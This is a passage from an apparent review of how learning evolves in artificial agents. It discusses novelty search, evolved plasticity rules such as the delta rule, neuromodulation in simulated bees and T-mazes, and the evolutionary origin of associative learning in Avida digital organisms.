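Lehman and Miikkulainen use "deception" more broadly than Woolley and Stanley. They attribute it to neural structure that brings no immediate benefit, which includes changes that leave fitness the same as well as changes that lower it. By that standard, the bees' long wait would also count as deception. Novelty search gets past a drop in fitness because it ignores fitness, but where fitness stays the same, it helps only if the new structure changes what the agent does. A reward input that leads to an unused neuron doesn't change behaviour, so selection for novelty can't favour it any more than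 selection for fitness can.

### Making variety pay

A designer can also keep selecting by score and change the maze. In *Novelty of Behaviour as a Basis for the Neuro-evolution of Operant Reward Learning*, Soltoggio and Jones (2009) started from the idea that reward learning has simpler precursors. A learner has to explore and exploit what it finds. They suggested that exploration grows out of varying behaviour and exploitation out of repeating it. An agent that varies its route regardless of reward is not yet learning, but it has one of the behaviours that learning needs.

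Soltoggio and Jones used a maze with two junctions in a row and four ends, and each agent made 200 trips. The program arranged the 800 agents in a line, divided them into groups of four and copied each group's winner over its neighbours, so a successful type could spread only slowly. Networks could have up to 12 neurons and used the same kind of evolvable plasticity rule as in the earlier T-maze. They ran every condition 30 times.

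For the first 100 generations, agents ran in a neutral maze with no reward to sense. An agent scored 0.2 for reaching any end without crashing, up to 40 in a lifetime. Some agents in the first random generation already managed this. A single connection from the junction input to the output made them turn the same way for life. Varying the route would not have lowered their score, but the simplest network prevailed.

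In the other maze, the bonus at each end fell from 0.2 to 0.1 when an agent visited, then recovered to 0.15, 0.175 and so on for as long as the agent stayed away. Under this rule, an agent that always returned to the same end would earn about 20 in a lifetime, compared with 37.5 for one that cycled through all four ends. Fitness rose gradually in this maze. The successful networks used the plasticity rule to keep reversing the sign of the weight from the junction input to the output, so the agent went to different ends on successive trips.

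At generation 100, Soltoggio and Jones moved both kinds of population into the same new maze. One end held a reward of 1.0 and the other three held 0.2, and the large reward moved to a random end every 50 trips, give or take 15. The agents also gained a reward input, which was not yet connected to anything. An agent that never changes its route averages 0.4 a trip here and scores about 80, and so does one that chooses at random. An ideal learner has to search for the large reward four times and needs 2.5 trips on average to find it. That makes ten trips of exploration out of 200, or 5%. The search costs 4.8 points, which leaves 195.2. (If the reward always moves to a different end, the learner also loses a little in discovering that it has gone, and the best average is nearer 194.)

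Populations from the maze that favoured variety evolved reward learning in fewer generations than the more repetitive populations, judging by the median of the best scores across the 30 runs. This is surprising because an ideal learner spends 95% of its life repeating itself. Soltoggio and Jones suggest that the hard part is evolving the ability to turn both ways. An agent from the neutral maze may have evolved only one turn.

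The variety-seeking populations' head start may have come from their working plasticity as much as from their varied behaviour. They arrived with a plasticity rule that already changed the important weight during life, while the example network from the neutral maze had a learning rate so low that its only weight did not change. The experiment cannot separate the two causes, because the plasticity produced the variety.

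In a further experiment, Soltoggio and Jones removed the separate first stage and put the depletion into the reward maze itself. They raised the large reward to 1.1, so that an agent returning to it every time would still collect about 1.0 a trip and the best possible score stayed the same. If depletion takes 0.1 from each end, as it does from the rich one, the average scores are as follows.

| Rule | Rewards that stay full | Rewards that run down |
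|---|---|---|
| Always the same end | 80 | 65 |
| A random end each trip | 80 | 77 |
| All four ends in turn | 80 | 82.5 |
| Ideal learner | 195 | 195 |

In a population without learners, selection doesn't favour varying the route when the rewards stay full, but when they run down, varying the route adds 12 to 17 points. Learning adds more than 110 points on top of that. Selection can therefore establish route variation before learning exists. Over 1,000 generations, more of the 30 runs reached high scores when rewards ran down than when they stayed full, although scores in the first hundred generations were lower. Few runs in either maze came close to the optimum.

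Soltoggio and Jones repeated the comparison with modulatory neurons, since neuromodulation had made this kind of task much easier. Evolution was then faster in both mazes, and it was still faster in the maze with depletion than in the other. This makes it less likely that the benefit depends on one kind of network. However, the result applies to T-mazes, where exploring carries very little risk. In a world where a wrong turn can be fatal, learning to wander would harm the population.

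### Who decides what counts as new

Novelty search does without a score, but someone has to choose how to describe behaviour. In the invented example above, recording the turns separately for two positions of the reward already steered the search towards agents that respond to reward. If the description had been the agent's total score, "always left" and "change arms on every trip" would have looked identical, and selection could not have favoured either for being new. *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search* examines this dependence by varying the function that maps each genotype to a behaviour. It focuses on how likely a genotype's descendants are to reach a given fitness, since a novel agent is useful to the search only if some of its descendants are good.

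Describing behaviour in more detail does not necessarily help novelty search. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports a task in which simulated robots had to share a resource to survive. Selection by fitness came close to the maximum score in ten of 30 runs and produced no workable solution in another ten, mostly because the populations got stuck early. Novelty search did consistently well with a simple description of behaviour, but its scores dropped significantly when the description included extra features.

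Learning may be hard for selection to find because there are so many possible behaviours. Ten trips in each of two lives allow about a million descriptions of behaviour, and 100 trips in each allow more than 10^60. Nearly all of them are useless, and a population can spend its whole run exploring them. In *BR-NS*, Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2021) expect harder real-world problems to require exploration in behaviour spaces with many dimensions, where ordinary distances may not make sense. Standard novelty search relies on such distances, and their alternative does without its archive of past behaviours.

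Other researchers have tried to keep performance as part of what they select for. *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021) describes a method that favours agents whose mutated offspring both perform well and differ from one another. The test used simulated walkers with a trap in their path. Walkers selected for performance alone never escaped the trap. With the combined method, they escaped in every run with a four-legged body and in most runs with a harder humanoid one. These walkers did not have to learn during their lives, so the result is evidence about deception in general.

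Two proposals avoid explicitly measuring novelty across the population. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) presents Sugar Search, in which new behaviour arises as a by-product of the environment and the objective, and reports results competitive with novelty search on the same deceptive mazes. The depleting T-maze works on a similar principle. In *Novelty Producing Synaptic Plasticity*, Yaman and colleagues (2020) evolved plasticity rules that make a single network produce as many different behaviours as possible within its lifetime, for problems where only one behaviour succeeds and agents get no signal that they are getting closer to it. Their agents would therefore vary first and find the reward by luck, which is the first half of what Soltoggio and Jones wanted.

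### The search or the network?

When a population fails to evolve a learner, its networks may be unable to learn, or evolution may be unable to find the right weights. Building a solution by hand can show which explanation is correct. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) looked for the simplest task on which ordinary evolutionary algorithms fail. Their agent moves along a line with a gradient, such as brightness. It has to walk uphill to a high threshold, then downhill to a low one, repeatedly. Either walk is easy to evolve alone, but combining them requires one bit of memory to store the current direction.

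They hand-wired networks that solved the task, and gave evolution networks large enough to contain such a solution. Every approach they tried failed, across two kinds of recurrent network and several fitness functions. They conclude that any evolutionary method will fail if it neither favours modular networks nor protects functions that have already evolved. Failures on one task don't support a conclusion that broad. The food-and-poison robots of Stanley and colleagues did evolve a loop that worked as a one-bit memory, though it had to switch only once. Still, a learner in a T-maze also has to switch between two opposite behaviours, and the gradient task contains no reward to interpret.

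In *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), evolved networks with neuromodulation stalled at 75% on parity tasks, where the answer is whether the number of active inputs is odd. Across more than 10,000 experiments, larger networks, other topologies and larger populations made no difference. Gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights together to reduce the error, reached 100% on the identical network, so the network could represent a solution that evolution failed to find.

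With two inputs, the simple rule "answer yes if either input is on" scores 75%, because it is wrong only when both are on. Like a good habit in the T-maze, it tends to get worse with small changes. The learner's rule in the T-maze also has the form of a parity problem. The agent should go left if it last went left and found a large reward, or last went right and found a small one. It needs to know both the last turn and the reward size to choose correctly, which is why the partial mechanisms in the first table bring no extra reward.

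Claret and colleagues removed the ceiling by letting the neurons' activation functions differ between tasks, with oscillating functions for parity and steadily rising ones for the rest. Evolution then solved five tasks at once in all 30 runs, in a median of 14 generations. The tasks have fixed answers and involve no learning within a lifetime, so the results apply to learning only by analogy. The improvement also depended on matching the right function to each task, which gave evolution considerable help.

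A more direct way to help evolution is to supply a learning rule, but the rule can do harm if its strength is wrong. *Provably Sub-Linear Two-Timescale NeuroEvolution with Online Plasticity* (2026) reports evolving populations with standard plasticity rules built in. In a continuous control task, a modest learning rate combined with a large enough population helped. With the Hebbian rule, the lowest learning rate gave the best result, and performance fell quickly as the rate rose, especially in small populations.

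Changing the environment during life does not guarantee that plasticity will help either. According to *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026), García-Galindo and Ahnert (2025) found that plasticity emerges when environments alternate, depending on factors such as the mutation rate and how often the environment switches. But in *Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026), evolving plasticity brought no gain when the task was to swing up a two-link pendulum whose lower link doubled in mass partway through. Populations that evolved plasticity along with the growth of the network took a median of ten generations to reach a fitness of 0.75, against three for the comparison runs. Their final median fitness was 0.775 against 0.786, a difference that was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

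The paper attributes the threefold delay to the larger search space, but the space grew only from 54 parameters to 56, which seems too little to explain it. Another possible cause is that the newly evolved weight changes disrupted networks that already worked adequately.

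## What kinds of learning does evolution find?

Evolved learners differ in where they store what they have learned and in the signal that corrects them. In the earliest experiments, the designers gave each network the right answer after every attempt, and evolution had to find a formula that used it. Other designers supplied only a reward, and some supplied no feedback signal, so the agents had to evolve one.

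### A learning rule written in 35 bits

In *The Evolution of Learning*, Chalmers (1990) evolved only the rule for changing a network's weights. Each network had two to seven inputs, plus a bias input that was always on, all connected directly to one output neuron. The genotype contained no weights, and every network began life with random weights between −1 and 1, so a population could not evolve inborn answers.

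The rule could use four quantities: the activity a of the input, the network's output o, the correct output t (the teaching signal) and the current weight w. Chalmers let the weight change be any combination of these four and their six pairwise products:

Δw = k0·(k1·w + k2·a + k3·o + k4·t + k5·w·a + k6·w·o + k7·w·t + k8·a·o + k9·a·t + k10·o·t)

The genotype was a string of 35 bits that set the scale k0 and the ten coefficients, each 0, ±1, ±2 or ±4. To score a rule, the program tried it on 20 tasks. For each task, a fresh network saw the same examples ten times, and the rule adjusted the network's weights after each example. A fitness of 50 was no better than guessing, and 100 was perfect.

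In the first generation of 40 rules, every score lay between 40 and 60. After 1,000 generations, the best rules of ten runs averaged 92.3. The second run ended with k0 = −2, k8 = 2, k9 = −2 and zeros elsewhere:

Δw = −2·(2·a·o − 2·a·t) = 4·a·(t − o)

This is the delta rule, also called the Widrow-Hoff rule, which engineers had known since 1960. It changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the activity of the input.

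Suppose one input is on with a weight of 0.5, the bias weight is −0.5 and all other inputs are off. The sum is 0, which the squashing function (here running from 0 to 1) turns into an output of 0.5. If the right answer is 1, both active weights grow by 4 × 1 × 0.5 = 2. The sum becomes 2.5 + 1.5 = 4 and the output rises to 0.98. If the same example were repeated immediately, each of these weights would change by only 0.07, because hardly any error is left. The weights of the inputs that are off don't change, since their a is 0.

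Chalmers estimates that perhaps 20% of runs found the delta rule. Random guessing would find it in fewer than 3% of runs, because only about one bit string in 1.5 million encodes the rule at any learning rate, and a run examines at most 40,000 strings. Selection could help because a partial rule is already useful, whereas a partial mechanism did not help the bees. For example, a rule that changes every weight by t − o, whatever the input, learns which answer is more common, and in one of Chalmers's tasks the answer is 0 for eleven examples out of twelve.

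Other runs found variants of the delta rule. One, Δw = 8·(a − 0.5)·(t − o), also adjusts the weights of silent inputs, in the opposite direction. It scored 98.3 and the delta rule scored 98.0, a difference too small to mean much. The learning rate mattered more. Another run found the delta rule with a rate of 1 instead of 4 and scored only 89.6.

To see whether the rules were general, Chalmers tested them on ten tasks that had not been used to evolve them. The rules averaged 91.9, almost the same as on the familiar tasks. Rules evolved on a single task scored 89.7 on that task but only 53 on new ones, barely better than guessing. Evolving on about ten tasks was enough to produce general rules. Chalmers doubts that the single-task rules count as learning. He compares them to a developmental process, in which experience only triggers a capacity that the genotype already specifies.

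Chalmers admits that he chose a formula he knew could express the delta rule. He adds that evolving backpropagation (the standard method for training networks with several layers) in the same way would take either a very complex encoding or one rigged in advance. So the result shows that selection can pick a good rule out of billions of bad ones when a designer has made sure that the formula can express a good one.

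Fontanari and Meir (1991) repeated the experiment with weights that could take only two values, as Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi describe in their review. The delta rule doesn't work with such weights because it relies on small changes. Evolution instead found directed drift, a rule that Venkatesh had recently designed by hand. When the network gets an example wrong, directed drift flips a randomly chosen weight from among those that pushed the output the wrong way. Rules that evolved on more tasks again did better on new ones. Fontanari and Meir also saw sudden jumps in fitness. Chalmers reports none, but his published curve averages ten runs and shows only every 25th generation, so sudden jumps would not be visible.

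In a third early experiment, evolution also shaped the network. Baxter (2025), *The Evolution of Learning Algorithms for Artificial Neural Networks*, describes work from 1992 that was first posted online in December 2025. Baxter asked whether local rules, which use only the activity at a connection, are enough for learning. The genotype determined which connections existed, which had fixed weights, and which followed a Hebbian rule that set their weights to +1 or −1. The best networks could learn all four Boolean functions of one variable: always 0, always 1, copy the input, and reverse it.

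Later methods put fewer constraints on the formula. In adaptive HyperNEAT, which the review also describes, a second evolved network computes each weight change from the positions and activities of the two connected neurons, so every connection can have its own rule. Researchers have also evolved whole learning programs. *Dynamical transitions in the evolution of learning algorithms by selection* does this and focuses mainly on the order of events during evolution.

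### A gate on plasticity

Outside a classroom, nobody supplies the right answer. A foraging bee gets nectar, which indicates how good a choice was but not what the better choice would have been. Moreover, the nectar arrives at one moment in a long flight, and a network whose weights change at every moment will overwrite what it learned from that one. Neuromodulation deals with this by putting a gate on the plasticity rule:

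Δw = m · η · (A·x_j·x_i + B·x_j + C·x_i + D)

Term A depends on the activity of the sending and receiving neurons together, B on the sender alone, and C on the receiver alone, while D does not depend on activity. The new factor m is the signal from the modulatory neurons. These neurons do not add to the activation of the neuron they target, and when m is 0, the target's incoming weights do not change.

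Soltoggio and colleagues print the whole network of one successful bee, so we can follow a weight change through it. The network has one output neuron and one modulatory neuron. The output neuron's initial weights are 0.30 from yellow, 0.175 from blue, 9.56 from the landing signal and −14.66 from the reward. The evolved rule has A = −0.79, D = −0.038, η = 0.79, and B and C both zero. On landing, the landing signal drives m close to 1.

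Suppose the bee lands on a yellow flower that fills its view. The sum reaching the output neuron is 0.30 + 9.56 − 14.66 × nectar, which the network multiplies by 3 and squashes into the range from −1 to 1. (These sums ignore a one-step delay in the network.)

| | 0.8 µl of nectar | 0.3 µl of nectar |
|---|---|---|
| Sum reaching the output neuron | −1.87 | 5.46 |
| Output after squashing | −0.99 | 1.00 |
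| Change in the weight from yellow | +0.59 | −0.65 |
| New weight from yellow | 0.89 | −0.35 |

After a good meal the weight from yellow rises, and the bee holds its course the next time it sees yellow. After a poor meal the weight turns negative, and the bee veers away. The minus signs on the reward connection and on A cancel out, so a tidier arrangement without them would have had no fitness advantage.

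At the start of life, a meal counts as good if it is above about 0.67 microlitres, where the sum is zero. A fixed threshold would fail in the third scenario, where even the poorer flower gives 0.8. But the paper's description implies that the rule changes every connection into the output neuron, including those from landing and reward. After the 0.8 meal, the landing weight rises to 10.15 and the reward weight to −14.19, which moves the threshold to 0.78. A couple of meals of 1.6 push it past 0.8, and from then on a meal from the poorer flower counts as poor. The network therefore responds to the difference between the nectar received and the amount expected from past meals. Neuroscientists had already recorded dopamine activity in monkeys that follows the same difference, which they call the prediction error.

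Of the 225 successful networks that Soltoggio and colleagues examined, 220 used the landing signal. In about three quarters, as in the printed network, landing excited the neurons while reward inhibited them. The modulatory signal in the printed network peaks at landing and stays low in flight, when the colour weights slowly decay. It drops to zero when the bee looks at the grey ground outside the field, about which there is never anything new to learn. The weights decay because A is negative. In flight a liked colour makes the output positive, so the rule shrinks the weight that produced it. If the gate were always open, this rule would erode the bee's preference at the full rate on every flight.

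### Do learners need the gate?

In the 2008 T-maze study, Soltoggio and colleagues let mutation determine whether networks had modulatory neurons, since an inserted neuron was as likely to be modulatory as ordinary. They used a single maze and a double maze, which had two junctions and four ends. Neuromodulation gave only a small advantage in the single maze but a considerable one in the double maze, where the networks that had it came close to the best possible score.

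In control runs where the modulatory signal had no effect, modulatory neurons still outnumbered ordinary ones because mutation kept adding them, so their number alone does not show that they were useful. The runs therefore continued for another 1,000 generations with insertion and duplication switched off and deletion left on. Modulatory neurons disappeared completely from the control runs, while networks in which they worked kept two on average. Since deletion affected both groups equally, selection must have removed the networks that lost working modulatory neurons.

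One double-maze network evolved a simple rule, with A, B and D all zero, C = −0.38 and η = −94.6. The weight change is therefore about 36 times the receiving neuron's activity times the gate signal, while inherited weights cannot exceed 10. Even a brief gate signal can thus change a weight drastically. In this study the gate signal could also be negative, which reverses the change.

The bees could also evolve learning without neuromodulation. *Neural Plasticity and Minimal Topologies for Reward-based Learning* (Soltoggio, 2008) tested which plasticity rules are enough by removing the gate and the term D, then evolving networks with every combination of the remaining three terms, with 30 runs per combination. The median run for each combination performed as follows.

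| Terms in the rule | T-maze, one way | T-maze with return home | Bees, fixed rewards | Bees, four scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | failed | good | fell short |
| B | failed | failed | failed | fell short |
| C | solved | good, with difficulty | failed | fell short |
| A and B | failed | failed | good | fell short |
| A and C | solved | solved | best | fell short |
| B and C | solved | solved | failed | fell short |
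| A, B and C | solved | solved | best | solved |

Soltoggio attributes the pattern to timing. A bee keeps its output high all the way down to the flower, so the colour, the choice and the nectar coincide, and the term A can link them. An agent in a maze must stop turning and walk down a corridor to reach the reward. By then its output has returned to the middle range, so a rule based on coincidence cannot link the choice to the reward.

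The other comparisons in the review mostly favour neuromodulation. Simulated foraging robots evolved learning faster with it, and one study found an advantage even in environments without reward. But in Polyworld, an artificial world where agents compete, it could improve or worsen foraging. In the 2008 maze study, disabling the gate in evolved networks made them perform worse than networks that had evolved with plain plasticity from the start. This counts against treating the gate as an optional extra, because evolution had built a different mechanism around it.

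### Memory without weight changes

Even a single neuron with fixed weights can hold a memory. Suppose it connects back to itself with weight 2 and computes its next activity as tanh(2x + input), where x is its current activity and tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If the activity starts at 0.1 with no input, it goes to 0.20, 0.38, 0.64, 0.85 and settles near 0.96. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.96. The neuron therefore has two resting states, and one input of −3 moves it from the upper state to the lower one, where it stays after the input ends. A network can use this one bit of memory to choose between two behaviours.

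The food-and-poison robots of Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2003) worked this way, and fixed-weight networks did at least as well on that task as plastic ones. According to Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi, Blynel and Floreano (2002, 2003) similarly found that recurrent networks of leaky integrators performed about as well as plastic networks. A leaky integrator is a neuron whose activation moves only part of the way towards its new value at each step, so it keeps a fading trace of the past. Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi conclude that the evolution of plastic networks was then a proof of concept, not yet a better way to get learning.

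Networks can learn without plastic weights, but evolution seems to find learning more easily with them. Soltoggio and colleagues (2008) found that fixed-weight networks did far worse than plastic ones in T-mazes. They acknowledge that the fixed-weight networks could in principle have stored the reward's location in their activity, but conclude that this solution is harder to evolve.

The type of memory a task requires may account for the difference. The poison robot had to switch once, in one direction. In the T-maze, a small reward has to switch the memory from left to right or from right to left, depending on the memory's current state. A single connection from the reward input pushes the same way in both cases, so a fixed-weight network needs additional neurons to combine the reward with the stored choice. A plastic network needs no extra neurons for this because its rule already multiplies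 signals together. With a negative gate signal, a term like C changes a weight in the direction opposite to the neuron's current activity. Fixed-weight networks still have the capacity for repeated switching, since Phattanasri and colleagues solved a task that required it with just three neurons.

### Agents that produce their own feedback

In all the reward experiments so far, the designers added a reward input but did not build in its meaning. The bee's network received a number, and evolution had to find connections that treated a higher number as better. Sheneman and Hintze (2017) go further in *Evolving autonomous learning in cognitive networks*, arguing that no signal from the world is good or bad in itself, and that animals had to evolve the machinery that turns food into positive feedback.

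Nolfi and Parisi (1993) had already evolved networks that supplied their own error signal, using what the review calls "auto-teaching" inputs. *Evolving Self-Taught Neural Networks* (Le, 2019) describes a later version that is easier to follow. Each agent has two small networks that receive the same input from three sensors, which report whether food is to the left, in front or to the right. The action module chooses the agent's movements. The reinforcement module has inherited weights that never change, and its output is the target for the action module. At every step, the agent adjusts the action module by backpropagation to slightly reduce the difference between the two outputs.

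The agents lived in a shared world and competed for 50 pieces of food. Populations that both evolved and taught themselves did better than populations that did only one. But how much the agents learned about their world is debatable. The teacher is inherited, and three on-off sensors allow at most eight input patterns, so evolution could have written the taught behaviour directly into the action module. Experience only determines which of the eight patterns an agent practises. The benefit may have come from lifetime changes altering the evolutionary search, as the Baldwin effect describes.

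In Sheneman and Hintze's task, an agent walks on a grid of 64 × 64 tiles, where an arrow on each tile shows the way to the goal. The agent has four commands, which make it walk forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing. The action each command produces varies from life to life, so no genotype can encode it in advance. The program multiplies an agent's scores across all 24 possible assignments of commands to actions, so doing well under a few cannot make up for failing under the rest. The agent receives no input indicating success or failure.

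The agents' brains were networks of logic gates instead of neurons. Some gates have random outputs, drawn from a table of probabilities, and the new feedback gates can alter their table during the agent's life. A feedback gate has one input for positive signals and one for negative ones, and evolution determines where in the network these connect. Suppose a gate has four outputs, each with a probability of 0.25. If positive feedback adds 0.20 to the probability of the output just used, it rises to 0.45 and the others fall to about 0.18 each. A gate can also store up to four of its recent outputs, because the consequences of a move may show up late.

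Of 300 populations with access to all types of gate, 244 evolved to use feedback gates over 500,000 generations. Their agents made mistakes early in life and then walked without errors. When Sheneman and Hintze kept the gates' tables from changing, performance fell sharply. The information the tables held about the current order of commands rose from about 0.25 at birth to about 0.8 at the end of life on their measure, and the increase was larger in better agents.

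The other 56 populations used a simpler strategy. Their agents repeated the last command whenever the arrow pointed straight ahead, and otherwise rotated until they got off the tile. They reached the goal 4.89 times on average, against 5.33 times for the populations with feedback gates. Sheneman and Hintze call this strategy a heuristic, not learning, although it resembles the crude learner in the food task that repeats an action after a reward and switches after a failure. The learning mechanism's advantage was only 9%, which may explain why almost a fifth of the populations ended up without one.

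### Tasks that no ancestor met

Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, returned to Chalmers's question of generality with harder tasks. In each trial, a network sees two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and then answers 0 or 1. A task specifies the correct answer for each of the four possible pairs, so there are 16 tasks. The network has to remember the first signal, which it does through recurrent activity, while its plastic weights store what it learns about the task over a life of 400 trials.

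The connection between two neurons has a total weight of W + Π·P. Evolution sets the inborn weight W and the degree of plasticity Π, while P starts each life at zero and changes with experience. The learning rule works by trial and error. Random nudges disturb the activity of individual neurons, and each connection keeps a fading record of the nudges that coincided with its input. After the network answers, the rule multiplies this record by a signal based on the error and adds the result to P. Over many trials, the network shifts towards activity that produced smaller errors.

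Miconi withheld from evolution the task of judging whether the two signals were the same. Miconi also withheld the opposite task, because a network could otherwise have evolved the solution and merely learned to reverse its answers. Evolution used the remaining 14 tasks. Each generation consisted of 1,000 mutated copies of one network, all given the same randomly chosen task and scored by their error over the last 100 trials. After 1,000 generations, the evolved network could learn the same-or-different task within a single life. That task is a parity problem, a type that other evolved networks had failed on. Miconi found it the hardest of the set, and three other withheld tasks were much easier.

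The unevolved network learned very little, even though all its connections were plastic and the learning rule was fully in place. Evolution had to find inborn weights and plasticities that made the rule work. Miconi looked for a pattern in them and found none. The experiment is therefore closer to optimising learning than to discovering it, although the first generation could barely learn. When Miconi disabled plasticity and evolved the networks again, with an easier withheld task, they failed on the training tasks too. Recurrent activity alone might have been enough in a larger network, but it was not enough with 70 neurons.

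The 2026 experiments described earlier also supplied the form of the plasticity rule and left evolution to tune it. Miconi's agents did not have to generate their own feedback either, since the program computed the error and fed it in.

Each of Miconi's agents also spends its whole life on one task. Animals learn many tasks, and a network whose plasticity is always active tends to lose old skills as it learns new ones, which is called catastrophic forgetting. The review reports that gating plasticity has led to some progress on this problem. Ellefsen and colleagues (2015) evolved neuromodulation together with modular networks to reduce forgetting, and Velez and Clune (2017) evolved signals that diffuse through part of a network, so that each task changed only its own region.

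## Does learning appear before it is optimised?

In their review, Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi claim that learning appears before it is optimised. In their account, a population starts with agents that do not learn. Evolution finds a weak learning mechanism by chance, and because even this gives its owner an advantage, selection then optimises it. Their example is the long fitness plateau and sudden jump in the 2007 bee experiment.

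The claim that learning first appears by chance and is then optimised is partly true by definition. Selection cannot improve a mechanism that does not exist, so a population that starts without learning has to acquire it before selection can optimise it. The rest of the claim could turn out to be false. The first learning mechanism might need little improvement when it appears, or it might come at the end of a long series of useful steps, in which case "by chance" would be the wrong description.

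### Other histories with the same curve

Evolution might assemble learning from parts, such as a reflex for backing out of a mistake, that were each useful for something else. Each part would raise fitness a little, and adding the last one would produce a learning mechanism.

Learning might also grow out of plasticity that evolved for another reason. The review by Soltoggio, Stanley and Risi lists several experiments, including Federici's in 2005, in which weight changes helped even though the task required no learning. Soltoggio and Jones's agents, which varied their routes, likewise used plasticity before they could sense any reward. In such a population, evolution would only have to connect reward to plasticity that already existed.

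Or the jump may come from the scoring. Suppose a T-maze agent's output at the junction is −0.8, well inside the range for turning left, and a small reward on the last trip raises it by 0.1. The agent still turns left. If later mutations increase the effect to 0.2 and then 0.4, the network is responding more and more to reward while the score stays the same. (Selection cannot see this progress either, so it would have to come from drift or from some side benefit.)

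All of these histories can produce a flat curve followed by a steep rise, so we cannot use the curve to distinguish them, but we could use three other tests.

| Account | Line of descent | Removing the new mechanism just after the jump | Rerunning evolution from before the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak discovery, then optimisation | Non-learners, then a poor learner, then better ones | A small loss, back to the old plateau | Learning returns in some runs, at very different times |
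| Assembly from useful parts | Parts raise fitness before any learning exists | The score falls to that of a good non-learner | Learning returns often if the parts are present and seldom if they are not |
| Plasticity borrowed from another use | Weights change usefully before reward affects them | Freezing the weights costs more than the jump gained | Learning returns more often from ancestors with plasticity |
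| Progress hidden by a threshold | Reward affects the network more and more, without changing its choices | The score falls to the plateau | Learning returns in nearly every run, at about the same time |

The rerun has to start from several ancestors. Under every account, the parent of the first learner is one reproduction away from learning, so rerunning evolution from that parent alone would do little to distinguish between the accounts.

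### Organisms on a nutrient trail

In a computer simulation of evolution, an experimenter can store every ancestor of the final organism and test each one on the task. Pontes, Mobley and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* using Avida, a system of small, evolving computer programs that copy themselves.

The first organism could reproduce but could not move or sense, because its program contained only empty instructions and one that made a copy. Mutations inserted, removed or replaced instructions. Some of the available instructions did arithmetic, compared numbers or stored them. Five others let an organism sense its location, turn 45 degrees left or right, and step forward or back. No single instruction produced learning by itself. A population could hold 3,600 organisms, and the better an organism did on the task, the faster its offspring ran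 their programs and reproduced.

The task was to follow a trail of nutrients. Sensing a location gave a number: 0 meant "straight on" and −1 meant "off the trail". Two more numbers marked left and right turns, and Avida drew them at random between 1 and 100 for each life. An organism could therefore inherit the meaning of 0 and −1, but it had to find out during its life which number meant left. Its score was

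task quality = (new nutrient locations visited − visits to empty locations) / nutrients on the trail

with negative results counted as zero. Organisms could not sense this score.

Pontes and colleagues evolved 50 populations in each environment. Each environment had four trails, and every newborn started on one of them at random. The environments differed in how the trails began.

| Environment | Start of the trail | Populations that finished the trail | Learners among them | Non-learners among them |
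|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed turn | First turn always right | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Two fixed turns | Always left, then right | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Nutrient cued | Turns vary, but the number of "straight on" cues before the first turn predicts them | 23 | 3 | 20 |
| Random start | Turns vary unpredictably | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most populations that finished the trail never evolved learning. Their organisms used what Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. At every turn they tried a default direction, and if that led off the trail, they stepped back and went the other way. They repeated the same mistake throughout their lives and typically scored 78–84%. The learners stored one of the turn numbers early in life and scored 97–99%.

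On one trail, a learner stepped off only once and scored 98%. Each mistake therefore lowered the score by about two points, which implies a trail of roughly 50 nutrients. An organism using error recovery scored 81% on the same trail, so it must have stepped off nine or ten times.

Pontes and colleagues reconstructed the lineages of the 11 learners in the table and of ten more from a second experiment. In all 21, the organisms first evolved movement, then sensing, then reflexive navigation, and then learning. In every lineage whose final organism learned by stepping off the trail, error recovery came before learning. Some learners descended from ancestors whose genomes encoded the first few turns of the trails. These learners never had error recovery and got lost on trails that began differently.

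The step from error recovery to learning always took a single generation. In one lineage, one mutation raised the score from 81% to 98%. It changed the order in which the program ran, so that after backing out of a mistake the organism stored the number it was sensing. The code for storing a number had been in the genome for many generations without affecting the score. The error-recovery reflex already detected mistakes and made the right correction, so no other change was needed.

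Avida organisms reproduce without mating, so the parent in this lineage is genetically the first learner without its last mutation. The parent scored 81%, as a good non-learner does, which fits the idea that learning was assembled from useful parts. The fit is imperfect because the storage code was useless until the last mutation and must have arrived by drift.

The random-start environment adds experimental evidence to the historical record. Its organisms had as much to gain from learning as the others, yet none got past the first turn, and no population scored above 4%. Pontes and colleagues conclude that learning needs predictable conditions in which simpler behaviours can evolve first. But these populations never evolved error recovery either, so the comparison is less specific to learning than it looks. They could not begin to navigate, and learning had no opportunity to evolve.

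In the lineage that jumped to 98%, the first learner was about as good as any organism that evolved later, so selection had little left to optimise. Other lineages better fit the claim that learning appears before it is optimised. Some early learners could learn only certain pairs of numbers, or needed several exposures to a turn before they got it right. Their descendants learned any pair, and eventually from a single exposure.

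Optimisation sometimes made learning less flexible. When the turn numbers kept the same meaning throughout life, some ancestors could revise what they had learned, but their descendants learned once and never revised it. In the second experiment, Pontes and colleagues swapped the two numbers about 85% of the way along the trail. Of 900 populations, 18 evolved some ability to relearn after a swap. Ten of those could relearn after any number of swaps, although their ancestors had experienced only one per lifetime.

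### Running evolution again

The biologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined replaying the tape of life to see whether the same living world would evolve again, but he thought the experiment impossible (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*). Computers make such replays routine on a small scale. In *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms*, Ferguson and Ofria (2023) ran 200 populations on a simplified version of the Avida trail. Learning evolved in 16 of them, and another 140 settled on the same kind of reflex, which Ferguson and Ofria call error correction.

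They then took four of the successful lineages and restarted evolution from every 50th ancestor, 50 times each, up to the 1,000th genetic change in the lineage. They repeated this for every ancestor in the stretch where the share of restarts that evolved learning rose most. In each lineage, one genetic change raised that share far more than the others did.

| Lineage | Change with the largest effect | Share of restarts that evolved learning | Effect on fitness at the time | Learning appeared at |
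|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484th | Rose to 92% | None | 537th |
| B | 104th | Rose from 44% to 80% | Increase | 195th |
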